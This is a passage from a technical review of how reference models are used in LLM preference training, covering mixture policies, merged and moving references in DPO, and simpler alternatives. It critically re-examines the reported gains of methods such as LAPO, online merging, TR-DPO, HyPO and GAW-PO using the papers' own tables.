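| Mixture, γ = 0.5 | 49.9% |
| Mixture, γ = 0.75 | 31.0% |
| Reference only, γ = 1 | 21.1% |
| Moving average, decay 0.999 | 44.5% |
| Moving average, decay 0.9995 | 36.2% |

Mixing in a small share of the reference model helped, and the best mixture also beat the two moving-average policies, with win rates of 60.9% and 73.0%. The win rate fell by nine points between γ = 0.125 and 0.25, then rose by four. Both changes are larger than the sampling error of about two points, so differences between training runs probably account for some of the variation, and the advantage of any one setting is uncertain. Munos and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration rather than a ranking of methods.

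It also doesn't show that averaging probabilities works better than averaging weights, because the mixture contains a fixed share of the original model, while the moving averages consist almost entirely of recent policies by the end of the 10,000 steps. A direct test would use an opponent with weights (1 − γ)θ + γθ_ref. Averaging weights did produce a good final policy in one case, where the averaged network, with a decay of 0.9995, beat the latest policy from the same run 65.9% of the time.

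### Training through the mixture

Logit-averaged policy optimisation (LAPO), from Gan and Zhu, trains the mixture itself. It averages the logits of a trainable policy and a frozen SFT model at each token and samples answers from the result. GRPO then updates the trainable policy based on whether the answers are correct, with no KL penalty.

For one token a, the gradient is

∇log π_mix(a) = (1 − γ) · [∇z_θ(a) − Σ π_mix(a′) · ∇z_θ(a′)]

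Ordinary training lacks the factor 1 − γ and has π_θ in the sum. Adam largely cancels a constant factor, so the change inside the bracket matters more. If the policy gives a high probability to a token that the SFT model gives a very low one, the mixture rarely produces that token. Training then does little to lower the token's probability under the policy, so it can stay high.

Nothing in this objective holds the mixture near the SFT model. Rearranging the average gives

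z_θ = z_ref + (z_mix − z_ref)/(1 − γ)

so the policy can produce any mixture that the reward favours by moving far enough. At γ = 0.5, its logits end up twice as far from the reference's as the mixture's are. The SFT model affects where training starts and which answers it explores, but doesn't limit where it can end. Gan and Zhu recognise that the policy's logits could grow until they overwhelm the reference, and include a rule that switches entirely to the SFT model if this makes the policy worse.

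So it matters which model a developer deploys. Gan and Zhu reported their main results for the mixture, but also tested its two parts on 200 problems per dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct and in the right format.

| Dataset and model size | SFT model | Trained policy alone | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1.5B | 39.5 | 53.0 | 67.5 |
| MATH, 7B | 68.5 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
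| MMLU, 1.5B | 40.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| MMLU, 7B | 64.0 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| Chinese school mathematics, 1.5B | 27.5 | 21.0 | 43.0 |
| Chinese school mathematics, 7B | 58.5 | 68.5 | 66.0 |

With the smallest model, the mixture did far better than the trained policy alone on both mathematics datasets. The policy alone used the right format in only 28.5% of its answers to the Chinese problems, compared with 70.5% for the mixture, as one would expect if it had relied on the SFT model for formatting. At 7 billion parameters, the trained policy alone was about as good as the mixture or slightly better, so the second network may be unnecessary. Gan and Zhu also suggest distilling the mixture into one network.

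Compared with GRPO with a KL penalty, LAPO raised accuracy by 7 to 15% on MATH and by 2 to 5% on the other two datasets. It also beat GRPO without a penalty in a test on MATH. But LAPO used two networks in these comparisons, while GRPO used one. LAPO's policy also started as the original Qwen model, while GRPO's started as the SFT model. In the earlier table, mixing those two models raised accuracy from 39.8% to 55.6% before any reinforcement learning. Much of LAPO's advantage could therefore come from combining two models with different strengths. A useful control would average the weights of the same two models and then run GRPO on the result.

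An automatic rule for adjusting γ during training added about 10% to the computation needed to generate answers and did about as well as a fixed γ of 0.5. LAPO can save computation elsewhere, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, and the SFT model makes such groups rarer. With the adaptive rule, four answers per prompt worked as well as eight.

### Mixed references inside DPO

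Mixtures are simpler in DPO. The loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so C(x) cancels and only the averaged log-probabilities remain. DPO therefore doesn't require sampling from the mixture or approximating it token by token.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, use this to connect DPO with SimPO, a loss that has no reference model and asks the policy to prefer the chosen answer by a fixed margin M. Write g_θ and g_ref for the difference between the average log-probability per token of the chosen answer and that of the rejected one, under the policy and the reference. Their loss is

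L = −log σ(β · g_θ − γ · β · g_ref − (1 − γ) · M)

At γ = 1 this is DPO with a correction for answer length, and at γ = 0 it is SimPO. Zhao and colleagues interpret M as the preference of an imaginary reference model that ranks every pair correctly by the same margin. No real model could do this without access to the labels, so it is perhaps clearer to say that lowering γ shrinks the SFT model's margin on each pair towards a constant.

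When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with length-normalised DPO, mixing in the reference model raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 44.3% to 47.5%. With ordinary DPO, mixing lowered the win rate from 41.9% to 40.2%. Removing the mixed reference from the complete method, which has other improvements too, lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 50.5%, but slightly raised it when Llama-3-70B was the judge. Mixing can help, but its benefit depends on the rest of the loss and is small in the best version.

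Le, Tran and colleagues, in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, combine references from different model families. Their objective has a KL penalty towards each one, which the identity above turns into a single penalty towards a geometric mixture. They didn't have that exact solution, and maximised a lower bound instead. This leads to a weighted harmonic mean:

π_ref(y|x) = 1 / Σ (w_k/π_k(y|x))

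For the earlier pair of distributions, the equal-weight harmonic mean is (0.79, 0.21) after normalisation, compared with (0.75, 0.25) for the geometric mean. The difference is far greater for whole answers, whose log-probabilities can differ by hundreds between model families. The harmonic mean then nearly equals the lowest probability that any reference gives, divided by that model's weight. Changing this weight from 0.1 to 0.9 shifts the log of the result by only 2.2, and even this shift cancels in DPO if the same model gives the lowest probability to both answers. The weights therefore have little influence unless the references nearly agree.

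Le and colleagues limit how far the other references' log-probabilities can differ from those of the policy's starting model, to keep training stable. When the policy started from Llama 2, adding Mistral as a second reference raised accuracy at predicting preferences by about 3 to 7 points over DPO. This measure overstates the policy's improvement because it scores answers relative to the combined reference and so uses the second model's knowledge at test time. Average scores on general benchmarks, which test the policy alone, rose by about one point with three references.

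They also set the weights separately for each pair, giving more weight to references that separate the two answers by a wider margin, whether or not they rank the answers correctly. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, found this rule unreliable. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with seven references of up to 14 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, the rule produced invalid gradients within five batches. Similar rules that did not use the current pair's label still gave most of the weight to Phi-3-Medium, which was confident but often wrong.

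Wu and Echarghaoui proposed four other rules, which did better than the original. But on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, DPO with a single reference beat every multiple-reference method for six of the seven references tested. On UltraFeedback, only one multiple-reference method beat single-reference DPO, and it weighted each reference's separate DPO loss by that reference's accuracy on held-out pairs. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mainly keeps the policy's text coherent, and that the policy learns mostly from the preference pairs.

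They suggest that several references may pull the gradient in contradictory directions, but in DPO a reference only changes how much each pair counts. The experiment was small, with 5,000 training pairs, three to five random seeds and little tuning, so larger policies could behave differently.

### What each kind of averaging costs

Merging after training requires both sets of weights only during the merge, and the resulting network takes no more memory or computation to run than the original. A token-level mixture has to run both networks whenever it is used, which roughly doubles the memory for weights and the computation per token.

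| What is averaged | Extra cost in training | Extra cost in use | Which models can be combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, once | None | None | Same architecture and usually a shared starting point |
| Weights, at every step | One stored copy, often already present | None | Same as above |
| Token probabilities | A second forward pass for each generated token | The same, unless distilled | Same vocabulary |
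| Log-probabilities of fixed answers | One pass per reference over the data | None | Any models that can score the text |

Training with a KL penalty already runs the reference model, but that model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Nash-MD and LAPO need the reference model during generation, which is slower because tokens are generated one at a time. LAPO also has to keep logits for the whole vocabulary during training. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the logits for a single 1,000-token answer take about 300 MB at 16-bit precision.

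Mixing references in DPO takes less compute than any other way of averaging probabilities. Le and colleagues calculate each reference's log-probabilities in advance, so they store only two numbers per pair for each reference. This works only if the answers and references are fixed.

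## Do the gains over direct preference optimisation hold across models?

Most merging methods have results from only a few models, and TPMM-DPO from just one. Two studies each compared one scheme with ordinary DPO on several models. Lu and colleagues tested their online merging optimisers on three models, and Gorbatovski and colleagues tested moving references on three sizes of Pythia and two versions of Llama-3-8B. Both groups conclude that their method beats DPO across models. The averages mostly support this, but many of the individual gains don't repeat from one model to the next.

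### Online merging on three models

Lu and colleagues trained each model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. Other models generated the answers in this dataset, so the data were off-policy. The benchmark average covers seven categories of ability, measured with 12 public benchmarks and a code-switching test. Each cell in the table gives the changes relative to ordinary DPO with AdamW for Qwen1.5-1.8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, in that order.

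| Method | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnDARE | +0.5, +1.1, +1.3 | +0.24, +0.12, +0.19 | +0.05, +0.28, +1.57 |
| OnTIES | +0.3, +0.5, 0.0 | +0.15, −0.08, +0.16 | +0.12, +0.91, +0.84 |
| Tuned KL penalty | +0.4, +0.1, +1.0 | 0.00, −0.23, +0.08 | +0.02, +0.08, −1.02 |
| Moving average of weights | 0.0, −0.2, +0.3 | +0.09, −0.32, +0.18 | −0.10, +1.24, +0.34 |
| ChildTuning | +0.3, −0.1, +0.2 | +0.03, −0.11, +0.14 | −0.04, −0.11, +0.95 |
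| LoRA | −0.1, +0.2, +0.6 | −0.07, −0.14, +0.07 | −0.23, −0.33, −0.16 |

The tuned KL penalty is ordinary DPO with the best β that Lu and colleagues found between 10⁻⁵ and 1. It achieved most of OnDARE's gain in the benchmark average on two of the three models, but it barely improved the preference scores and lowered AlpacaEval 2 by a point on Llama-3-8B. Only OnDARE improved all three scores on all three models.

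Some of those improvements are too small to distinguish from noise. Lu and colleagues report that the judge's inconsistency produces a standard deviation of about 0.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.05 on MT-Bench. If the errors are independent, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.7 on the first and 0.07 on the second. OnDARE's AlpacaEval 2 gains on the two Qwen models are well within that noise. The gain of 1.57 on Llama-3-8B is outside it, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which optimiser achieved it. In the table of absolute scores, OnTIES has 25.67 and OnDARE has 24.94, which would swap the two gains shown above.

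The MT-Bench gains are more consistent across models. OnDARE's gains on Qwen1.5-1.8B and Llama-3-8B are more than twice the noise, and its gain on Qwen1.5-7B is a little less than twice. But the noise estimate covers only variation in the judge's scoring, not variation between training runs with different random seeds. The two preference tests can also give sharply different results. On Qwen1.5-7B, the moving average of weights had the largest AlpacaEval gain in the table and the largest MT-Bench loss.

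### Where the benchmark gains come from

The benchmark average gives each category equal weight, regardless of how many questions it contains. On Llama-3-8B, OnDARE raised the code-switching score, which is the share of answers that stay in the right language, by 6.6 points and the function-calling score by 3.0. The changes in the other five categories add up to −0.1, so these two categories account for the whole 1.3-point gain in the average. The code-switching category has only 244 queries, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about 3 points, which makes even the 6.6-point increase uncertain.

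The largest gain came in a different category on each Qwen model, with reading comprehension rising by 4.9 points on Qwen1.5-1.8B and code-switching by 4.1 on Qwen1.5-7B. Without its best category, OnDARE's average gain would be −0.2 on the smallest model and about 0.5 on the other two, though this is a harsh test because it always removes the most favourable result. Instruction following, reading comprehension and code-switching improved on all three models. Mathematics and coding did not, and OnDARE lowered the coding score on two models.

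Unequal tuning may have added to the gains. Lu and colleagues tried six learning rates for AdamW, but for the other methods they searched a grid with at least three values of each setting. That makes at least 27 combinations for OnDARE if the grid covered its pull weight, reserve rate and learning rate. If results differed only by chance, the best of 27 would beat the best of six by about 0.7 standard deviations on average. Lu and colleagues don't mention a separate validation set for choosing the settings. The extra tuning could account for the small AlpacaEval gains, but not for the MT-Bench gains if judge noise were the only source of variation.

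### Other losses and weaker penalties

Lu and colleagues also ran both optimisers with IPO and KTO, but only on Qwen1.5-7B and without AlpacaEval 2. The next table gives absolute scores.

| Loss | Average: AdamW | OnDARE | OnTIES | MT-Bench: AdamW | OnDARE | OnTIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.4 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 7.18 | 7.30 | 7.10 |
| IPO | 58.1 | 57.0 | 57.3 | 7.06 | 7.09 | 7.34 |
| KTO | 58.3 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 7.18 | 7.46 | 7.42 |

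OnDARE raised the benchmark average by 1.1 points with DPO but lowered it by 1.1 points with IPO. Ordinary IPO didn't lower the average below the reference model's 57.3, so it had no alignment tax on average, but OnDARE introduced a small one. With KTO, both optimisers improved both scores. OnDARE had the higher benchmark average with DPO, and OnTIES had it with IPO and KTO, so the better optimiser on this measure also depends on the loss.

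Another test on the same model suggests that online merging is useful when β is far too small. At β = 0.1, OnTIES and AdamW performed similarly. When Lu and colleagues weakened the penalty by lowering β, AdamW's benchmark average fell further than that of OnTIES. At β = 0.001, AdamW scored 6.25 on MT-Bench, well below the reference model's 6.97, while OnTIES stayed above 6.9. The SFT delta may not be what protected the model, though, because dropping most of each update also makes the policy change more slowly.

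### Moving references on three sizes of Pythia

Gorbatovski and colleagues chose α = 0.6 for soft updates and τ = 512 for hard updates from their sweep on Pythia 2.8B, then used the same values for the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 again compared the answers with those of the fixed-reference model. The table gives the win percentage minus the loss percentage.

| Loss and update | Anthropic-HH: 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B | TL;DR: 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
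|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, soft | +10.0 | −5.6 | +4.0 | +4.6 | −7.8 | −1.2 |
| DPO, hard | +3.0 | +2.2 | +5.2 | +5.4 | +8.4 | −3.6 |
| IPO, soft | +8.8 | +1.2 | −1.6 | −2.2 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| IPO, hard | +13.2 | +2.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +14.3 | +9.2 |
| KTO, soft | +3.0 | −0.4 | +3.4 | +4.0 | +6.8 | +0.2 |
| KTO, hard | +6.8 | −2.0 | +8.8 | +6.4 | +15.0 | +16.6 |

Each margin has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of those below 8 could be due to chance. The paper also gives two different margins for hard updates with DPO on Anthropic-HH at 2.8 billion parameters, +3.0 here and +7.6 in the sweep.

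The soft update's gains do not hold across models. With DPO at 6.9 billion parameters, it won 35.0% of comparisons and lost 40.6% on Anthropic-HH, and won 40.0% and lost 47.8% on TL;DR. Neither loss is conclusive alone, but a two-sided sign test on both together gives a p-value of about 0.02. The results at 6.9 and 12 billion parameters are the fairer test, because the settings came from the smallest model. At those sizes, soft updates won 5 of 12 comparisons, with an average margin of −1.6 points. Two of the losses, both with IPO on TL;DR, are larger than chance would normally produce.

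Hard updates did better, winning 9 of the 12 comparisons on the larger models with an average margin of +6.3. The paper's introduction highlights gains of 8.4, 14.3 and 15.0 points on TL;DR, all from hard updates at 6.9 billion parameters. At 12 billion, the 8.4-point gain becomes a 3.6-point loss.

The large IPO gains on TL;DR are hard to attribute to the method. With τ = 512, the only refresh comes 61 steps before the end of the run, and it is implausible that this produced a margin of 14.3 points. A weak baseline run seems more likely. If so, the soft update, which lost to the same baseline by 9.0 points, was worse than the table suggests. The KTO runs may have had more refreshes, because splitting the pairs into single answers doubles the number of examples.

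### Larger gains on Llama-3

The Llama-3 experiments used two starting points. For the base version, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained model on UltraChat conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback. For the instruct version, they started from Meta's finished chat model, which generated eight answers to each prompt. A small ranking model selected the best and worst to make on-policy pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates for Arena-Hard.

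| Model and loss | AlpacaEval 2: fixed | Soft | Hard | Arena-Hard: fixed | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| Base, IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Base, KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Instruct, DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| Instruct, IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 30.5 | 33.8 | 34.5 |
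| Instruct, KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 26.4 | 29.2 | 30.9 |

On the base model, the gains of 9 to 15 points with DPO and IPO are far larger than the reported standard deviation of each AlpacaEval score, which is about 0.8. On the instruct model, the gains with DPO are only 2.5 to 3.2 points, and the Arena-Hard results are within the confidence intervals of about 2 points either way. The paper describes the improvements as statistically significant on both benchmarks, which is too strong for those results.

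KTO is the exception on the base model. The soft update raised its score by 0.5, less than the reported standard deviation, although the paper's text describes the result as a slight fall. The shared settings partly explain this. All the TR runs in the table used α = 0.8 or τ = 32, the values that worked best for DPO and IPO, but KTO reached 20.7 at both α = 0.6 and τ = 256.

Gorbatovski and colleagues selected these settings on AlpacaEval 2, so the scores in the table are the best of several attempts on the same test. The selection probably added little to the DPO and IPO gains, since neighbouring settings also did well. For example, TR-DPO scored 24.3 at α = 0.7 and 26.4 at τ = 16.

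However, these settings are close to the worst ones for Pythia. Both the model and the data changed between the experiments, so it isn't clear which change explains the difference.

### Baselines from another paper

The fixed-reference scores for Llama-3 come from the paper that introduced SimPO, whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues copied, so differences in code or tuning could look like gains from a moving reference. The sweep over α largely rules this out for DPO on the base model, because a difference between laboratories would not make scores rise with α within Gorbatovski and colleagues' own runs. TR-DPO scored 17.2 at α = 0.1, about the same as the SimPO paper's baseline, and rose fairly steadily to 27.3 at α = 0.8.

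Baseline scores from other papers offer a check on the copied scores for the instruct model. *AlphaDPO* (2024) tuned its own baselines and reports 40.2 for DPO, 35.9 for IPO and 38.3 for KTO. The DPO and IPO scores closely match the copied ones. The KTO score is 5.2 points higher than the copied one, which would erase the soft update's gain and reduce the hard update's gain from 8.2 points to 3.0. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports 41.8 for DPO on the same model. Against that baseline, the soft update's gain with DPO falls from 3.2 points to 1.7.

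Comparing the two main studies also shows how much the data matters. Both used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 22.9 on AlpacaEval 2 in one study and 24.9 in the other. Ordinary DPO raised the score by 1.2 points in Lu and colleagues' off-policy experiment, while the copied DPO baseline, which used on-policy pairs, scored 15.4 points above its starting model. In *AlphaDPO*, using a better reward model to rank the answers raised DPO's score from 40.2 to 51.9. These differences are much larger than the gain from adding either merging method to DPO on this model.

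### What the judges reward

Both studies rely on GPT-4 judges, which favour long answers, so correcting for length matters. *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains that a statistical model separates the effect of length from that of quality, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. According to Zhao and colleagues, the correction raises AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. That correlation is for a whole leaderboard, so it doesn't guarantee that the test can correctly rank two versions of one model whose scores differ by a few points.

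On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, much of the gain in raw win rate probably came from the moving reference making answers longer. With DPO, the soft update raised the raw win rate by 8.9 points, from 37.9% to 46.8%, but the length-controlled rate by only 3.2 points. On Pythia 2.8B, however, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that TR-DPO generally produced shorter answers than DPO at a similar KL divergence. On the Llama-3 base model, the raw and length-controlled rates rose by similar amounts, so length does not explain those gains.

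Length can also affect the corrected score. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a loss designed to make DPO less sensitive to length raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's length-controlled rate from 35.6 to 40.9 and shortened its answers from 437 tokens to 356. That gain is larger than either merging method's gain over DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Neither merging study reports answer lengths with its AlpacaEval scores, which makes their smaller gains harder to interpret.

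### Over-optimisation and general abilities

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested their claim about over-optimisation most directly on only one real language model, Pythia 2.8B, with Anthropic-HH. They varied β and plotted GPT-4's ratings of the answers against the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model. At low divergence, fixed and moving references did equally well. At higher divergence, the fixed-reference models deteriorated sooner, and the moving-reference models reached a higher peak. This held for DPO, IPO and KTO. The Llama-3 gains are consistent with less over-optimisation, but confirming that would require a similar plot for Llama-3.

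The moving reference made little difference to general abilities on Llama-3. Overall scores on MixEval, a mixture of questions from existing benchmarks, were between 0.8 points lower and 0.5 points higher than with a fixed reference. The large preference gains on the base model therefore came with no visible extra loss of general ability, but the method did not reduce the loss that preference training can cause (the "alignment tax") either.

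The individual MixEval scores are too noisy to add much evidence. Every score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is 0, 25 or 50, which suggests that the test included only about four questions. Moving references lowered the score on MATH in 10 of 12 comparisons but raised it on GSM8K in 9 of 12, although both test mathematics. Two automated methods for bypassing a model's safeguards succeeded at least 94% of the time against every model tested, so moving references made no practical difference to safety under attack.

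### Newer and larger models

All of these models are now old, and the largest has 12 billion parameters. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which does not study moving references in DPO, reports a length-controlled rate of 59.4 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 before any further training. This is well above 43.6, the best Llama-3 result in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments. A method that helps a weak SFT model may help one that starts so high less. The Llama-3 results are consistent with this, since a moving reference improved DPO by about 9 points on the base model and about 3 on the instruct model.

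Non-exhaustive searches found no replication of either study on a model family from 2025 or 2026. One-off merging has moved to larger models, and *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests it on Gemma-3 27B. Qwen's team has used online merging to train its own models, but the reports on those models don't compare it with ordinary DPO. TR-DPO is easy to try, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents it as a remedy for an outdated reference model, but *AlphaDPO* doesn't include it among the seven baselines in its main comparison.

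The closest test on newer models, *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), changes the reference in a different way. It trains a policy once with DPO or SimPO, then uses that policy as a fixed reference for a DPO run on the same data, starting again from the original model. On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points on average and the Arena-Hard win rate by 2.6, with learning rates and β tuned for each experiment.

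The reference in Pre-DPO comes from a first training run, so it starts ahead of the policy, and it gives more weight to pairs that run learned well. A moving reference lags behind the policy, and Pan and colleagues warn that updating it often could weaken regularisation and make the pairs' weights more alike. Their results show that a reference other than the SFT model can still help on newer models, but they didn't test whether merging the policy into the reference also helps.

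## Could a simpler change do the same work?

Merging adds at least one setting to tune, and some versions also need an extra copy of the weights. A developer could instead adjust β, switch to another loss or collect different preference pairs. Merging is worth using only if it does something these changes can't.

### Tuning β

In theory, lowering β could achieve everything that a moving reference does. After k hard updates, the optimal policy is the same as for a fixed reference with a coefficient of β/k. If training always reached its optimum, policies trained with fixed and moving references would lie on a single curve of answer quality against KL divergence from the SFT model. But when Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β on Pythia 2.8B, the moving reference gave better answers at high divergence, and they conclude that lowering β is not enough. The result was similar when they compared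 models whose answers were equally varied.

This comparison controls for β and for how far the policy has moved. It doesn't control for selection, because the researchers chose α = 0.6 and τ = 512 after these settings had beaten DPO on GPT-4's ratings of the same 150 prompts. A moving reference acts like a β that falls during training, so the closest simple substitute would be a schedule that lowers β directly. The researchers kept β constant within each run and left such a schedule to future work. They also note that a lower β keeps the gradient weights near 0.5 and preserves the curvature of the loss. If curvature explained the gain, lowering β should have produced it too.

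Lu and colleagues compared optimisers at the same β, without matching how far each moved the policy from the reference model. At β = 0.001, AdamW's MT-Bench score fell sharply while OnTIES stayed near the reference model's score, but a policy that had hardly moved would also have stayed there. A run with AdamW at a lower learning rate would have shown whether the merging mattered. There is also little reason to choose such a small β for this model, since AdamW beat the reference model at β = 0.1. The result suggests that OnTIES protects against a badly chosen β, but not that it outperforms AdamW when β is chosen well.

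### What β cannot reach

Some policies cannot be reached by either changing β or merging. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) define an ideal policy π* whose probabilities match people's preferences. If people prefer answer A to answer B two times out of three, π* writes A twice as often as B. A loss meets their strong interpolation criterion if its best policy moves from the reference to π* as β falls from its largest value to its smallest. It meets the weak criterion if its best policy instead moves from the reference to one that always gives the most preferred answer. They prove that DPO and IPO meet the weak criterion but not the strong one. No similar loss that compares the two answers' probabilities relative to the reference can meet the strong one either.

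For DPO, the reason follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is log π* plus a constant, so the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · (π*)^(1/β). Suppose π* gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in one of Hu and colleagues' tests, and the reference gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6.

| β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
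| 10 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Answer B's ideal probability is 0.3, but no value of β gives it more than about 0.12. Merging doesn't help, because both forms of it stay on the path in the table. Averaging a trained policy with its reference approximates the optimum for a larger β, and using a moving reference approximates the optimum for a smaller one.

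A different loss can leave that path. Hu and colleagues propose two, which they call EXPO. One of them trains the ratio π_θ(y_c)/(π_θ(y_c) + π_θ(y_r)) towards the target

γ · p_ref + (1 − γ)

where p_ref is the same ratio for the reference model. This also averages the reference with something else, but it averages preferences instead of weights or log-probabilities. On Pythia 2.8B, both EXPO losses had higher win rates than DPO and IPO against the datasets' chosen answers. Whether π* is the right goal depends on the use, since a developer who only wants the best answer may not mind losing the variety.

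They also prove that DPO-like losses can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. These losses reward some movement away from the reference on every prompt. Merging with a single γ doesn't separate good changes from bad ones either, because it scales them back together.

Merging has an advantage over tuning β in one common situation, when each prompt has only one labelled pair. DPO's optimum then doesn't depend on β, so β matters only because training stops early. Merging constantly pulls the weights towards the reference model, which still gives training a point to converge to. Switching to IPO does too, and is simpler.

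### Repairing the loss

DPO measures a policy's progress relative to the reference, but the finished model generates answers without it. If the reference strongly prefers the rejected answer, DPO's gradient fades while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. Let m_ref be the reference's log-probability for the chosen answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. Their method, HyPO, replaces m_ref in DPO with max(0, m_ref), which ignores the reference when it prefers the rejected answer and leaves DPO unchanged on other pairs.

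A moving reference also revives such pairs, but less selectively. The table gives gradient weights at β = 1.

| Pair | DPO | DPO just after a hard update | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| m_ref = −3, m_θ = −1 (still wrong) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| m_ref = +1, m_θ = +3 (already right) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Yuan and colleagues compared HyPO directly with a moving reference and with SimPO, a loss that uses no reference model. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

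| Method | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B instruct | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| SimPO | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| TR-DPO (moving reference) | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
| HyPO, complete | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |
| HyPO with the ordinary reference | – | – | 29.3 | 45.3 |

TR-DPO, the method with the moving reference, beat DPO on all four models. This independently supports Gorbatovski and colleagues' findings. But removing the reference altogether, as SimPO does, worked about as well. SimPO was about two points ahead of TR-DPO on both Mistral models and about one point behind on both Llama models.

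The complete version of HyPO is more than a small change to the loss, because it uses a model already trained with SimPO as its reference and adds a fixed margin that the policy must exceed. With the ordinary reference, it falls below TR-DPO on both Llama models. Ignoring the reference on wrongly ranked pairs, without either addition, gains 4.7 points over DPO, averaged over raw and length-controlled win rates on these two models. The moving reference gains about 5.8. The simpler change therefore achieves about four fifths of that gain, and training with it took almost exactly as long as with DPO.

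When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other answer, HyPO pushes harder towards the wrong one, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They also compute margins from total log-probabilities, so the reference often scores a rejected answer higher simply because it is shorter. HyPO could therefore favour long answers. On the Mistral instruct model, it raised the raw win rate by 16.5 points over DPO but the length-controlled rate by only 3.8, though the Llama results don't show this pattern.

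Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, keep the reference and change how much each token of the rejected answer counts. A rejected answer often contains useful material, such as correct steps in a calculation, and DPO makes all of it less probable. Before training, they compute each rejected token's gradient and take its dot product with the gradient for the chosen answer, and with the average gradient for all chosen answers in the dataset. If s is the larger of these products, the token's weight is

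w = σ(−s / s_max)

where s_max is the largest absolute value of s in that answer. Tokens whose gradients agree with the chosen answer's get weights as low as 0.27, and conflicting tokens get up to 0.73.

The GAW-PO experiments used Olmo-3-7B, a recent open model, trained on about 209,000 preference pairs. Scores are averages of three runs on 11 benchmarks. At β = 0.1, the SFT model scored 39.86, SimPO 40.63, DPO 41.02 and GAW-PO 41.99. The differences were much larger at lower β. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and had lost almost all its ability by β = 0.002, where GAW-PO's score rose to 47.82, higher than DPO's at any β. In Lu and colleagues' small-β test, OnTIES kept the MT-Bench score at about the reference model's level, whereas GAW-PO scored higher at small β than at normal settings.

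The weights reduce the total penalty on every rejected answer, which might make training gentler, but the choice of tokens also matters, because random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse. The learning rate is a more serious concern. Both methods used 10⁻⁵, at least ten times the rates in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, and a lower rate might have kept DPO stable at small β. Computing the weights for GAW-PO also took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, although later runs on the same data can reuse them.

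### On-policy data and forgetting

The training data may matter more than the loss or the penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time, then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. They compared SFT on a larger model's answers with GRPO, which trains on the policy's own answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

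| Training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles (Countdown) | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

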